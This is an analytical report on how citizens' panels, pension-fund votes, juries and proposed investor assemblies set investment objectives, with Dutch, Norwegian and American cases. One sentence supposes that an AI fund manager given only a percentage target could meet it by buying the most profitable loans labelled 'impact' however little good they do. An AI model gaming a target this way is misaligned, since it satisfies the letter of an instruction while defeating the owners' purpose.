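The researchers surveyed the panel before the first session and after the last. One question asked members when they wanted the fund to invest sustainably. The possible answers were only if it raised their pension, if it had a positive impact (even at some cost to their pension), for moral reasons (whatever it achieved and even at some cost), not at all, and no opinion. Borrowing terms from philosophy, Bauer and colleagues call members who gave the second answer consequentialists, because they judge an action by its results, and members who gave the third non-consequentialists, because they judge it by a principle. For example, a member who wants to sell tobacco shares only if fewer people smoke as a result is a consequentialist, while one who wants to sell them because it is wrong to profit from tobacco is a non-consequentialist.

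| Share of panel members who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Want more sustainable investing | 23.8% | 62.8% |
| Have no opinion on whether there should be more | 66.7% | 16.3% |
| Expect it to do more good than ordinary investing | 56.1% | 90.7% |
| Don't know how it would affect their pension | 61.0% | 34.9% |
| Would accept a lower pension for it | 55.8% | 53.5% |
| – because of its results | 20.9% | 44.2% |
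| – on principle | 34.9% | 9.3% |

The jump in support mostly came from people who had no opinion before. The percentages imply that 14 members had an opinion at the start, of whom 10 wanted more sustainable investing. At the end, 36 had an opinion and 27 wanted more. Support among members with an opinion rose only from 71 to 75 percent. The panel helped people form views, which were much like those other members already held.

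The share who would accept a lower pension hardly moved, and the researchers conclude that deliberation did not change how much return members would sacrifice. But they asked whether members would accept a loss, not how large a loss, so the answers cannot establish that. With only 43 people, the study could also have missed a fairly large change in the share.

The clearest change was in the reasons members gave. Bauer and colleagues argue that people who don't understand how an investment affects the world fall back on simple rules, such as never owning oil companies, and drop them as they learn more. Members who rated their knowledge of sustainable investing one point higher on a seven-point scale were 11.7 percentage points more likely to judge investments by their results and 10.4 percentage points less likely to judge them by principle. One participant was surprised to learn that a fund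 that sells its shares in Shell also gives up its influence over the company.

Another possible explanation is that members changed their minds about whether sustainable investing does good. By the last day nearly everyone believed it does, up from just over half. The consequentialist answer was that the fund should invest sustainably if this has a positive impact, so a member who had become convinced that it does might choose this answer without having changed how she reasons about right and wrong.

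The panel had no control group, so nobody knows how members would have answered the second survey if they had not taken part. Some may have changed their answers because of the news, because they had already considered the questions once, or because they wanted to please their hosts. The researchers offer indirect evidence that the panel was responsible. Besides the link with knowledge, they point out that members did not become more optimistic about returns, as they might have if the experts had been promoting sustainable investing. About twice as many members expected sustainable investing to lower their pension as to raise it, both before and after the panel. The researchers also acknowledge that different experts might have led to different results. A future panel could test its effect cheaply by sending both surveys to the volunteers not chosen in the lottery, who numbered 101 here.

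### From survey answers to a utility function

Economists describe preferences with a utility function, a formula that gives a higher number to outcomes a person likes better. Bauer and colleagues propose one for a member choosing s, the share of her risky investments that is sustainable:

U(s) = E[ ( (1−α)^(1/ρ) · V^((ρ−1)/ρ) + α^(1/ρ) · W^((ρ−1)/ρ) )^(ρ/(ρ−1)) ]

V = Rc + sΔR

W = Ic + s(1 − η + ηΔI)

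E is the expected value. V is her financial return, made up of the return on conventional investments, Rc, and the difference sustainable ones make, ΔR. W is what she gains from investing by her values. It consists of the impact of conventional investments, Ic, and a part that grows with s and may depend on the extra impact of sustainable ones, ΔI. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about W relative to V, and ρ is how easily one makes up for the other. η, also between 0 and 1, is how much results matter to her.

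The survey questions correspond to parts of the formula. Whether a member wants more sustainable investing indicates s. What she expects for her pension indicates ΔR, and the good she expects the investments to do indicates ΔI. Her reasons indicate α and η. The value of α is 0 if she cares only about her pension and above 0 if she would accept a lower one. In the latter case, η is near 1 if she cares about results and near 0 if she acts on principle.

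If the fund replaces coal shares with greener ones and emissions do not change, ΔI is 0. W still rises for a member with an η of 0, because she no longer owns coal, but it stays the same for a member with an η of 1. The panel raised members' η and their estimates of ΔI, while α and ΔR stayed roughly the same.

A trade-off rate follows from the formula. The return that a member would give up for one more unit of W is

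(αV / ((1−α)W))^(1/ρ)

If ρ is 2 and V equals W, a member with an α of 0.1 would give up 0.33 units of return and a member with an α of 0.9 would give up 3. Both would choose the same answer in the survey, because it distinguishes only between an α of zero and an α above zero. The researchers present the function as an illustration and do not estimate its parameters. The function also describes a person deciding about her own savings, and the researchers note that impact would need more weight in a vote on a shared fund.

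### The same people a year later

In 2025, 30 of the 43 panel members answered the question about their reasons again.

| Reason for wanting the fund to invest this way | Last day of the panel | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Its results | 15 | 11 |
| Principle | 4 | 11 |
| Only if it raises their pension | 5 | 7 |
| Don't want it | 2 | 1 |
| No opinion | 4 | 0 |

Bauer and colleagues describe the shift towards results as apparently durable, because people most often gave the same answer as before. Nine of the 15 who had cared about results did so, but only half the whole group did. Reasoning from principle was back at 37 percent, about as common as in the full panel before the first session. The comparison is not exact, because the later question was about impact investing rather than sustainable investing in general. Still, the table is poor evidence that three days permanently change how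 people reason. Opinions about policy lasted better, with 22 of the 30 wanting more impact investing on the panel's last day and 20 a year later.

### Forty-nine recommendations and one question

The panel made 49 recommendations. Some were about financial safety, such as spreading investments over many companies. Others gave the fund little to act on, such as one that asked for "a good balance between financial performance and sustainability". The board could accept a recommendation, reject it with an explanation, or ask the whole membership. It accepted several immediately, including investing more in companies with better records on human and labour rights, pressing companies harder on the environment, and investing in Dutch social housing.

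The board referred to the members a recommendation to expand impact investing from 1 to 10 percent of the fund's assets. Impact investing here means lending to unlisted companies for projects with a social or environmental aim, such as recycling raw materials. The board thought this was feasible and could benefit society. But such loans may earn less and carry more risk, which would affect everyone's pension, so the board wanted broader support.

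The panel itself had only narrowly backed the 10 percent, with 52.4 percent in favour. In that day's survey, which named no figure, 79.1 percent wanted more impact investing. The researchers acknowledge that leaving out the figure may have raised support. Asking people only whether they want more of something can therefore give a misleading idea of how much more they want.

The board also decided what members could vote for. It capped the expansion at 5 percent, half of what the panel had asked for, and offered a range of 2 to 5 percent because impact investments are made in large chunks. Bauer and colleagues defend the board's role because trustees have a legal duty to protect members' pensions and, in this design, guard against harm to particular groups while members judge the values. But in an earlier version of the paper, they note that trustees may have political views or interests of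 their own. A panel doesn't solve that problem if the trustees choose which of its 49 recommendations go to a vote. The panel could have chosen the question instead, with the board free to reject it publicly.

### What members read before they voted

In May 2025 the fund emailed all of the roughly 220,000 members for whom it had a valid address and invited others through its newsletter. They could vote to stop impact investing, keep it at 1 percent or expand it to between 2 and 5 percent, or say they had no opinion. The board promised to carry out the most popular choice. The results tables include 13,691 voters, which matches the study's public registration, so the 13,619 in the paper's abstract appears to be an error.

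Members read that impact investments might earn less than others and carry more risk, and that this could affect their pension. They also read that 1 percent of the fund was about €350 million, or €3 of each member's monthly contribution. These figures show the amount the fund would invest, not what a member might lose. If impact investments earned 2 percentage points a year less than the rest of the fund, raising their share from 1 to 2 percent would lower the fund's return by 0.02 points a year, and raising it to 5 percent would lower it by 0.08 points. After thirty years at a 3 percent annual return, a sum saved at the start would be about 0.6 percent smaller in the first case and 2.3 percent smaller in the second. Many members might accept the first loss and refuse the second, but the ballot did not distinguish between them.

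The researchers say that most voters understood that their pension might suffer. Only 29.6 percent of all voters expected a lower pension, while 41.8 percent had no view. Among voters with a view, 50.9 percent expected a lower pension.

### How the weighting and the counting rule decided the result

Only about 6 percent of the members who received an email took part. Voters were 62.6 years old on average, compared with 45.5 for the whole membership, and over half were retired, compared with 13 percent of all members. The researchers therefore estimated how the vote was affected by age, gender, income and whether a member was working in retail, had left the sector or had retired, and used these estimates to correct for the differences between voters and members.

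| Option | Votes as cast | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Expand to 2–5 percent | 33.7% | 41.5% |
| Keep at 1 percent | 36.7% | 31.3% |
| Stop | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| No opinion | 16.4% | 14.0% |

Keeping the 1 percent won in the unweighted vote, but expansion won after weighting. Age alone accounts for a shift of about that size, since support for expansion fell by roughly half a point with each year of age. The board had approved the weighting method before the vote and the researchers had registered it, so nobody could have chosen it to get a particular result. The fund also told members that it would ensure their opinions had a representative influence. The weighting assumes that the young members who ignored the email think like those who answered it, and nobody can check this from the votes.

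The paper's introduction gives shares of 47.9, 38.6 and 15.6 percent for voters with an opinion, which add up to 102.1. The shares in the table above add up to 100, and expansion falls short of half in both sets. After weighting, 44.5 percent of voters wanted to put 1 percent or nothing into impact investing, and 41.5 percent wanted to put in more. If those who wanted to stop impact investing preferred staying at 1 percent over an increase to 2 to 5 percent, keeping the 1 percent would have beaten expansion in a direct vote.

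Bauer and colleagues chose the plurality rule, under which the most popular option wins, because it is easy to understand and always produces a result, which gives members a reason to answer honestly. They also cite Duncan Black to support it, since the options run from less to more. But Black's theorem supports the middle voter's choice, which here was no change. The result also depended on the board's decision to offer expansion as one option. If the ballot had offered 2 to 3 percent and 4 to 5 percent separately and the supporters of expansion had split evenly, each option would have received about 21 percent and keeping the 1 percent would have won.

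### Did voters follow the panel?

The researchers also used the vote to test whether members follow a panel's advice, and registered the plan four days before voting opened (Bauer 2025, *Bringing Democracy to Finance*). A random 30 percent of voters read that a panel of fellow members had spent three days with experts and that 85 percent of the panel wanted more impact investing. Another 30 percent saw the same figure but read that it came from a 15-minute survey. This was true, since the panel had filled in such a survey on its last day. The remaining 40 percent saw neither message. The 85 percent figure excluded panel members without an opinion, and voters were not told that the panel had supported its actual recommendation with only 52.4 percent in favor.

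Hearing about the panel raised support for expansion by 8.6 percentage points, and hearing about the survey raised it by 7.6. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so voters seem to have responded to what their fellow members thought, not to how those members had reached their views. The researchers had expected the panel to have a larger effect. It may still have had a small extra effect, because the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 3 points, according to the calculation in the registration. The two messages were also more alike than they might have been, since the one about the survey said that respondents had received extensive information.

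This result is discouraging for people who hope that a panel can speak for a whole membership. If voters react the same way to any survey of people like themselves, a badly run panel's advice could influence them as much as a good one's. People who trusted the fund more also responded more strongly, so the fund has a further responsibility to report the panel's views accurately.

The researchers argue that panels can reduce polarisation, because information about the panel moved both left-wing and right-wing voters towards expansion. Without information, 51.4 percent of left-wing and 26.8 percent of right-wing voters supported expansion. Learning about the panel raised support by 10.8 percentage points on the left and 7.0 on the right. Support grew proportionally more on the right, but the gap between the two sides widened from about 25 points to 28.

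The information also helped expansion win. Of the voters who received none, 36.9 percent chose expansion. If nobody had received any, and everyone it persuaded would otherwise have voted to keep the 1 percent, expansion would still have come first, but by only about 37 percent to 36. A fund that runs an experiment inside a binding vote should say beforehand whether the experiment may affect the result, or count only the control group.

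### What a manager could do with the result

In the paper's abstract, the researchers write that the fund will increase its impact investments from €300 million to €1.2 billion. In the earlier version, Bauer and colleagues wrote that the investments would increase by between €300 million and €1.2 billion, and the percentages on the ballot support this. The fund has assets of €30 billion, so going from 1 percent (€300 million) to between 2 and 5 percent (€600 million to €1.5 billion) is an increase of €300 million to €1.2 billion. The board decides the amount within that range.

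Members also voted on the themes and regions of the impact investments. A mix of environmental and social projects won the vote on themes. The fund told members that the money would probably do more good in developing countries, but only 5.2 percent wanted to invest mostly there, while 32.9 percent preferred the Netherlands and 41.1 percent a mix of regions. Many members therefore seem to care who benefits, not just how much good the money does.

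An objective needs five parts, and the panel and the vote together supplied some of them.

| Part of the objective | What members settled | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Social and environmental impact as well as return, in a mix of themes and regions | The proportions of the mix |
| Trade-off rate | Nothing | How much return a given impact is worth |
| Limits | 2 to 5 percent of assets, with a ceiling chosen by the board | The exact share |
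| Time period | Nothing | When the fund should reach the range and how long the decision holds |
| Measures | Nothing | What counts as impact and how to measure it |

A manager can follow an instruction to hold 2 to 5 percent of the fund in impact investments, and the board can easily check whether the manager has complied. But the manager cannot tell from this instruction whether to make a loan that would cut a company's emissions and earn one percentage point less than the market rate. An AI manager given only this instruction could meet the target by buying the most profitable loans labeled "impact", however little they achieved.

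A three-day panel would have time for harder questions. The fund could have estimated its members' trade-off rate by asking them to choose between pairs of portfolios. Bauer and colleagues suggest one panel on risk, in which members would weigh possible losses against higher expected returns, and another on how to share gains and losses between generations.

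## Citizens' panels on national wealth and the proposal for investor assemblies

The Dutch pension fund's board had promised to answer its panel and had the power to carry out the panel's recommendations. A Norwegian citizens' panel on the country's public fund, Framtidspanelet (the Future Assembly), had neither advantage. Seven non-profit organisations convened it, and the government promised nothing. From January to April 2025, its 56 members, drawn by lot, discussed how the country should use its wealth.

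### How the Future Assembly worked

The seven conveners were Save the Children, Norwegian Church Aid, Caritas, WWF, the Norwegian Children and Youth Council, Future in Our Hands, which campaigns for lower consumption, and the think tank Langsikt. They asked how Norway could use its wealth "to the benefit of the world, ourselves and future generations" and split this into three questions: which values should guide the choice, which of the world's problems Norway has especially good reasons to help solve, and how the country should use the oil fund now and later.

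According to the Future Assembly's own report, *The Citizens Assembly for Norways Future* (2025), the organisers invited 40,000 randomly chosen adults by text message or digital post, and 3,785 (9.5 percent) volunteered, compared with 0.8 percent at the Dutch fund. The organisers then drew 66 people, with quotas for sex, age, region, education and vote in the 2021 election. The quotas mattered most for education. Pope, who advises DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' panels, reports in *Norway's citizens want to share their fortune with future generations* (2025) that three quarters of the volunteers had been in higher education, but only about a third of those drawn had. People aged 16 to 24 received 19 of the 66 seats, more than their share of the population, because the organisers counted them as also representing children under 16.

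Ten people dropped out after the first online session. Nobody left once the members had met in person.

Members met for eight working sessions, six online and two over weekends. They heard from Knut Kjær, the first head of the oil fund; the fund's head of sustainability risk; a deputy governor of the central bank; and researchers on poverty, climate and war. Only one session, held online in February, was mainly about the fund. In March the members began writing proposals and opened their drafts to comments from outsiders. In April they voted anonymously, and a proposal needed more than 75 percent support to become a recommendation.

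### Nineteen proposals, four of them about the fund

Nineteen proposals passed, fifteen of them on other matters, such as pandemic research, roads and power grids, stronger armed forces, rules for artificial intelligence and better conditions for business. One is for parliament to use citizens' panels more often and make them permanent if they work, which 89 percent supported. Another is to let the population vote on "major matters of principle".

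The four on the oil fund read, in the panel's own translation:

- Parliament should write rules that "earmark what the return from the Oil Fund should be used for" in the state budget.
- "A specific percentage" of the fund should go to sustainable investments in developing countries, "where we accept higher risk and lower returns".
- Parliament should write "clearer guidelines for the use of the oil fund in cases of crisis".
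- The fund should be told to carry out "a rapid upscaling" of its renewable energy investments until it meets "the target of 2%".

A fifth proposal, to "reduce the return requirement in the Oil Fund for sustainable investments", won a majority but fell short of 75 percent. Under this proposal, Norway would also have to avoid investing in industries such as arms and fossil fuels.

The earmarking and crisis proposals are instructions to politicians about payout and would not change how the bank invests. Earmarking might not change the budget either. If the state already spends more on education, health and infrastructure than it takes from the fund, it can obey the rule by relabelling money it already planned to spend. The remaining proposals concern the manager's objective, and the table includes the one that missed the threshold.

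| Part of the objective | What the proposals contain | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Development in poorer countries; renewable energy; less social inequality and environmental damage | How to weigh these against one another |
| Trade-off rate | Members accept lower returns and higher risk | How much lower and how much higher |
| Limits | "A specific percentage" for developing countries; 2 percent for renewable energy; no arms or fossil fuels (below the threshold) | The specific percentage |
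| Time period | "Rapid" growth in renewables; lower returns "in the short term" (below the threshold) | Any date |
| Measures | Monitoring of both return and social benefit (below the threshold) | What to count as social benefit |

The 2 percent is the only number in the table, and the panel seems to have misunderstood it. The ministry's mandate lets the bank put *up to* 2 percent of the fund into unlisted renewable energy infrastructure, so the bank could hold none and still comply. In May 2025 it held about 0.1 percent, according to *What to do with 1.7 trillion euros?* (2025), a report on a German website about citizens' panels. Reaching 2 percent would take some NOK 400 billion at the fund's value at the end of 2025. The members may well have wanted that, but they worded their proposal as catching up with an existing goal, when it would make an optional investment mandatory.

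The fifth proposal has a similar flaw. The mandate requires the bank to seek the highest return it can get, so there is no required return to reduce. Oddly, more than three quarters of the members would accept lower returns for investments in developing countries, but fewer would accept them for sustainable investments in general. Perhaps they were more willing to give up return on a fixed slice of the fund than on an open-ended category, which would be sensible. They may equally have disliked the part about arms and fossil fuels.

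The members gave few numbers because, as one of them, Jonas Krogh, told Pope, most had expected to be very exact about spending but gradually decided to leave the details to experts. That is reasonable for roads or school lunches, but not for the trade-off rate, which is the one detail that experts cannot supply. The members saw this, and in their report they ask whether Norway should tolerate lower returns to do more good, and who should decide where the line goes. They also admit that they ran out of time for some of the hardest questions.

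The 75 percent rule may also have made the wording vaguer. A proposal for "a drastic increase" in spending on renewable energy and sustainable innovation in Norway failed with 70.2 percent of the vote, but passed once the word "drastic" was removed. (No whole number of votes out of 56 gives 70.2 percent, but 33 out of 47 does, so some members probably did not vote.) A group that needs broad agreement can usually reach it by removing whatever people disagree about, which in an instruction to a fund manager is often the amount.

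### Conveners with causes

Save the Children, WWF and the other groups lobby the government on the issues they put to the panel. Climate philanthropies paid part of the cost, which Pope puts at €430,000 and the German report at about €324,000.

Cathrine Skar of SoCentral, the non-profit that ran the process with the Danish group We Do Democracy, answered this objection when Pope interviewed her. She said the conveners wanted to find out what the public thought and knew the result might go against them. She added that they could give only a short presentation at the start, and that many of the recommendations did not match their positions. The recommendations support her last point. They include stronger armed forces, lower barriers for business and a leaner public sector, which one would not expect from a panel that aid and environmental groups had steered.

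The weakness lies more in the question and the evidence. Asking which of the world's problems Norway has good reasons to help solve presumes that there are some. Members were never given the option of voting for the present policy, under which the fund pursues return and parliament does good through the budget. Ohren (2026) reports in *The Norwegian Future Panel*, an entry in a database of public participation, that the members did not shape the agenda. Ohren sat on the advisory board that endorsed the process. The conveners officially had no influence on what members heard, yet farmers from Zambia addressed the panel through Norwegian Church Aid. The director of Norfund, the state's investment fund for developing countries, spoke at the first weekend, and three of the nineteen recommendations mention Norfund with approval. This need not be improper, since people can only recommend institutions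 they have heard of, but a different list of speakers might have produced different proposals.

As safeguards, six academics and other specialists helped the organisers find speakers, and an eleven-member council monitored the balance of the information. Kjær sat on the council and was also a speaker, so the council was not fully separate from the speakers.

The other objection is that nobody with authority had asked for the panel's recommendations, so the conveners could bind only themselves. They promised to reply in writing within a month, publish the recommendations unedited, present them at a seminar in parliament, and assess after a year what had come of them.

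### What the politicians did

The panel presented its report to members of parliament on 13 May 2025. The climate minister, Andreas Bjelland Eriksen, told the broadcaster NRK that Norway needed more such panels, but by June the government had not responded to the panel's recommendations. A local Centre Party candidate took up the panel's cause in her newspaper. Kjær told Pope that the members had impressed him, that the media coverage had disappointed him, and that parties would find it hard to turn the report into programmes.

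The fund did become an election issue that summer, but for another reason. The bank had sold the fund's shares in several Israeli companies. It had also sold those in the American company Caterpillar, because the Israeli army used Caterpillar's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. The Socialist Left party said it would support a Labour government only if the fund sold its shares in companies involved in the war in Gaza. In September the American State Department said it was very troubled by the Caterpillar sale.

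On 4 November 2025 parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions, on a proposal from the Labour government that passed with votes from the right. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, told parliament that seven companies made up 16 percent of the fund's shares and that the existing rules might force the fund to sell the world's largest companies, after which it would no longer be a broad index fund. HotNews.ro's *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei, care suspendă regulile de investiții etice ale fondului*, a Romanian version of a Reuters report, adds that the three parties Labour relies on to pass its budgets condemned the move, and that the Conservatives voted for it but questioned the haste. The government denied that it acted out of concern about the United States.

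The most important decision about the fund's ethics in twenty years took less than two weeks, from the minister's statement on 23 October to the vote. Parliament has not changed the fund's main aim. In Stortinget's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om Statens pensjonsfond 2026* (2026), the finance committee restates that aim as the highest possible return at an acceptable risk.

### Nine experts and a precise rule

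Three days after the vote, the government appointed a committee to review the ethical guidelines. Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, chaired it, and five of its nine members were professors. One of them, the economist Alexander Cappelen, had helped to draft the first guidelines in 2004 (Halvorsen, 2025, *Alexander W. Cappelen joins review of the Oil Fund's ethics*). The terms of reference start from the existing purpose and return target (Norwegian Government, 2025, *Vedlegg II til kongelig resolusjon 7. november 2025*). They also require the committee to involve civil society, for instance through a workshop, according to a letter to the committee (Kvekerhjelp and KFUK-KFUM, 2026, *Innspill til utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond*). This brings in organisations that already have a settled view, which are easier to consult than citizens who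 don't.

The Council on Ethics (Etikkrådet) is the independent body that had recommended exclusions to the bank's board. Its annual report, *Årsmelding 2025*, explains that while the committee worked, the council kept sending the bank information about companies but could no longer advise on excluding them. The bank made no ethical divestments in that time, according to *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*, a Reuters story carried by MyJoyOnline.

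The committee reported on 15 October 2026. It proposed keeping the ban on companies that help make nuclear weapons, but exempting those based in countries that are both recognised nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and allies of Norway. The fund could then invest again in American, British and French arms makers such as Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems, possibly tens of billions of dollars, according to HotNews.ro's *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran*. The committee also proposed that the council should only assess risks and lose its right to recommend exclusions. On 28 October the council's head, Brandtzæg, said he would resign if this became policy, because the council would become a powerless advisory group. He argued that the old system had made exclusions consistent and predictable and kept politics out of them, according to ABC Color's *El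 líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026).

None of these proposals is in force. The finance ministry plans to present its own in spring 2027, and parliament must then approve them. According to Blueconomy's *Norvegia, il fondo sovrano pronto a investire nelle armi nucleari*, a public consultation is expected first, with a vote around the middle of the year. The committee's proposals would have enough support to pass if the government adopts them.

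The nuclear exception is far better as an instruction to a manager than anything the Future Assembly wrote. Anyone with a list of treaty members and a list of Norway's allies can apply its two conditions, and an AI manager could do so without guessing. But the rule also depends on a value judgment about whether Norwegians should profit from weapons they rely on for their defence. Stoltenberg has called it paradoxical that Norway relies on its allies' nuclear weapons for protection and buys arms from companies its fund may not own. The Future Assembly came close to the same paradox when it recommended stronger armed forces while more than half its members backed a text against investing in arms. That text contained several other ideas, so the vote doesn't show what they thought about arms alone. A panel that spent one weekend on this single question could have told the committee something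 useful.

Parliament will have to vote on the experts' result, which it did not have to do with the panel's. Citizens who dislike the vote can take it into account at the next election, although an election covers so many other issues that it is an imprecise way to object to one clause.

### A jury for each company

Tjøtta (2026), an economist at the University of Bergen, proposes in *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral* that Norges Bank should name companies for exclusion and that a jury of twelve Norwegians drawn by lot should decide each case. Exclusion would require at least ten votes. The jury would vote in secret and give no reasons, and each company would get a new jury. Tjøtta would also abolish all the written criteria.

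Tjøtta draws on Adam Smith, who thought that people sense right and wrong through experience and find their reasons later. If so, a rulebook cannot capture ethics, and clever people can use it to justify almost anything. The committee behind the first guidelines reasoned that owning shares in a wrongdoer is like holding the door for a bank robber. Tjøtta replies that even the door-holder's guilt depends on whether the robber threatened him, whether he was paid and what he knew. The council advised selling the shares in Caterpillar because the company knew that its ordinary bulldozers, sold to the American government, would end up with the Israeli army. Tjøtta thinks the same reasoning would exclude Apple, Microsoft and Google, whose ordinary services the army probably also uses.

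Tjøtta is also scornful of how mechanically the rules work. In 2016 the bank excluded more than 50 companies and bonds for mining or burning too much coal, in a decision that averaged 17 words per company. He compares this to giving an artificial intelligence the criteria and asking it for a list. He means this as a criticism, but it is close to what anyone who wants to give an AI manager an objective would hope for.

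The jury would have the opposite problem, which some arithmetic brings out. Suppose 80 percent of Norwegians would exclude coal companies of a certain kind, and that jurors vote as they would have done without any discussion. The chance that at least ten out of twelve say yes is the sum of the chances of ten, eleven and twelve:

66 × 0.8¹⁰ × 0.2² + 12 × 0.8¹¹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹² ≈ 0.56

Fifty juries judging fifty such companies would exclude about 28 and keep 22, and the only difference would be who was drawn for each jury. Discussion would shift these odds, and Tjøtta wants a high threshold because he thinks wrongful exclusions damage trust in the fund. He expects the bank to bring fewer and better-prepared cases. Still, a manager could not learn a rule from verdicts without reasons, and a company could not learn what to change, so exclusions would no longer be "predictable", to use Brandtzæg's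 word.

### An assembly of 150 investors

The members of an investor assembly would write rules for many companies, whereas Tjøtta's jurors would judge one. Hart and colleagues designed the assembly for the large American index funds, in response to pass-through voting, which few investors use and which offers ready-made menus. The assembly would decide how a fund should vote on environmental, social and political questions.

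Each investor receives lottery tickets in proportion to the money she has in the fund. Suppose a million investors have $20,000 each and another million have $10,000 each. The first group owns two thirds of the money, so it gets 100 of the 150 seats and the second gets 50. Within each group, the organisers draw people until they have the right number of men and women, or of any other groups they wish to balance. Nobody can be drawn twice for the same assembly, so a pension fund that owns a tenth of an index fund would almost certainly get one seat but could not get more. Each member has one vote, because Hart and colleagues want arguments rather than money to count in the discussion. Investors who prefer to direct their own votes can leave the scheme, even after they have seen the results.

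The assembly would meet in the autumn, ahead of the next spring's shareholder meetings. Over a first weekend, members would discuss in small, changing groups, put forward topics and choose at least two. A committee of members would pick the experts and the reading. A month later the assembly would meet again to debate and adopt voting guidelines, with 60 percent needed to pass. The fund could overrule a guideline at first, but would have to justify this in detail. The next autumn, a new draw would bring in new members, who could check how the fund had used its discretion. Two weekends in person would cost about $1.1 million, or less than a dollar a year for every $1 million invested in Vanguard's funds tracking the S&P 500.

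Under one of their sample guidelines, the fund would support cuts in carbon emissions as long as they cost no more than $100 a tonne. This trade-off rate covers cases that no member has thought of. If a proposal would cost a company $30 million and save 400,000 tonnes, the cost is $75 a tonne and the fund votes yes. If it would save only 200,000 tonnes, the cost is $150 a tonne and the fund votes no. Experts would have to estimate the costs and the tonnes. Hart and colleagues add that activists would start to tailor their proposals to the limit. Another sample guideline, to prevent "undue animal suffering", would leave the manager about as much discretion as Norway's term "responsible" does.

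It is unclear whether 150 strangers would choose the first kind of sentence or the second. The Dutch panel had three days and the Norwegian one had eight sessions, and neither produced a price. Two weekends therefore look short, especially since members would spend part of them choosing topics. An organiser could help by asking members to choose between priced options, as the Dutch pension surveys do for risk.

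Hart and colleagues chose the assembly's size and threshold to make it unlikely that a minority view wins by chance. If 49 percent of investors favour something, their formula gives it about a 37 percent chance of winning a simple majority among 150 people, and about a 0.3 percent chance of reaching the 60 percent threshold. Their printed figures are slightly lower, at 34.3 and 0.1 percent. They deliberately ignore the opposite mistake, in which a majority view fails. The table shows the chances of both mistakes for their assembly and for Tjøtta's jury, again assuming a perfect lottery and that nobody changes their mind.

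| Support among all owners | Chance of passing: jury, 10 of 12 | Chance of passing: assembly, over 60 percent of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 8% | 47% |
| 70% | 25% | 99% |
| 80% | 56% | Nearly 100% |

The larger body is much better at telling a clear majority from an even split. But when 60 percent of owners want a change, it still fails to act about half the time, which favours the fund's current policy.

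### Five criticisms

Hart and colleagues raise five criticisms of their own idea, one of which is that people drawn by lot lack expertise. They answer that members would not have to work out an interest-rate hedge, only say whether they would accept a slightly lower return so that slaughterhouses treat animals better, and that experts can advise on the facts. In the French citizens' convention on climate, members heard economists argue for a carbon tax, rejected it as unfair, and followed expert advice on much else. The distinction between facts and values works well once a question has been written. Writing the question is harder, and the Future Assembly went wrong there with its 2 percent figure, even though the fund's own managers were among its speakers. A technical editor allowed to correct facts but not aims would have caught the mistake.

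The second worry is capture, since members would hold real power and never face an election. Hart and colleagues compare the assembly with today's proxy advisers, who they say soften their recommendations about companies that buy consulting from them. Assembly members would have no career in the role to protect, and they could vote in secret and stay anonymous until they finish serving. They would have to promise not to trade on what they learn. As evidence, Hart and colleagues cite juries, which agree with judges about 75 percent of the time. They also cite lower corruption in countries with juries, but concede that much else could explain it. In a fund, a one-sided briefing is a likelier danger than bribery, and anonymity protects members less well against it.

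Hart and colleagues call self-selection the weakest point, because some people can't afford to attend and others aren't interested enough. Pay and expenses help those who can't afford it. To address the lack of interest, they would not announce the topic beforehand, so that an assembly on emissions doesn't fill up with environmentalists. This improves on the Dutch and Norwegian panels, whose invitations drew people to a known subject. They would also survey all investors in advance and match the assembly to the results, which they say is easy because a fund has everyone's address. But only about 6 or 7 percent of the people the Dutch fund emailed took part in its votes, and an assembly matched to the views of such a group would copy its bias.

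The governance concern is that whoever runs the process decides the outcome. The proposed investor assembly differs most from the real panels on this point. In the Netherlands the fund set the subject and the board chose what went to a vote, and in Norway the conveners wrote the questions. The investor assembly would choose its own topics and experts, which would leave it less time to weigh options.

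Finally, the shareholder proposals that these guidelines cover are not binding, so companies can ignore them. Hart and colleagues reply that large funds can vote against directors who ignore them. When State Street began a campaign against boards with too few women and its two rivals joined in, 495 American companies added a female director. Norway's fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, far less than the three firms hold in America, so directors would have much less to fear from its guidelines unless other investors voted the same way.

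### Lots in a fund with equal shares

Proportional lots are the most disputable part of the American design because they give rich investors more chances to be heard. In a public fund with equal shares, every owner would have the same chance of being drawn, as in the Future Assembly's lottery, and the rule against drawing anyone twice would be unnecessary.

How to represent children and future citizens needs more thought. Under a strict reading, a four-year-old owns as much as her mother and should have a lottery ticket too. Somebody would have to use it for her, and giving it to parents would give large families extra chances. The Future Assembly's extra seats for the young are a rough substitute, which assumes that a 20-year-old's views are closer to a child's than a 50-year-old's are. Neither lotteries nor surveys can include people not yet born, which matters most for the yearly payout.

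The right to leave the assembly's scheme also works only for shareholder votes. An assembly's result on the equity share or the payout would bind everyone, including the millions of people not drawn for it, so an assembly advising on either would need the backing of a parliament or a popular vote.

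## Referendums on how public money is invested

An assembly on the payout or the equity share would need a referendum. Every adult citizen may vote in one, and the result can bind a government. Few places have held a referendum on what a public fund or a central bank should own, but Alaska, Switzerland and Washington State have, and some of their ballots included a number.

### Alaska's savings and its dividend

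Alaska, like Norway, used oil income to build a fund that the state holds for all residents. Voters created this Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. The amendment requires the state to save at least 25 percent of its mineral royalties and some related income, and to use the principal only for investments that earn income. The legislature decides which investments qualify and what happens to the earnings. Ballotpedia's *Alaska Ballot Proposition 2, Permanent Fund Amendment (1976)* lists 75,588 votes for the amendment and 38,518 against, a majority of 66 percent. The Alaskan journalist Cole, in *The Permanent Fund at 50*, thinks the timing was essential, because people could more easily decide to live without the money before most of it had arrived.

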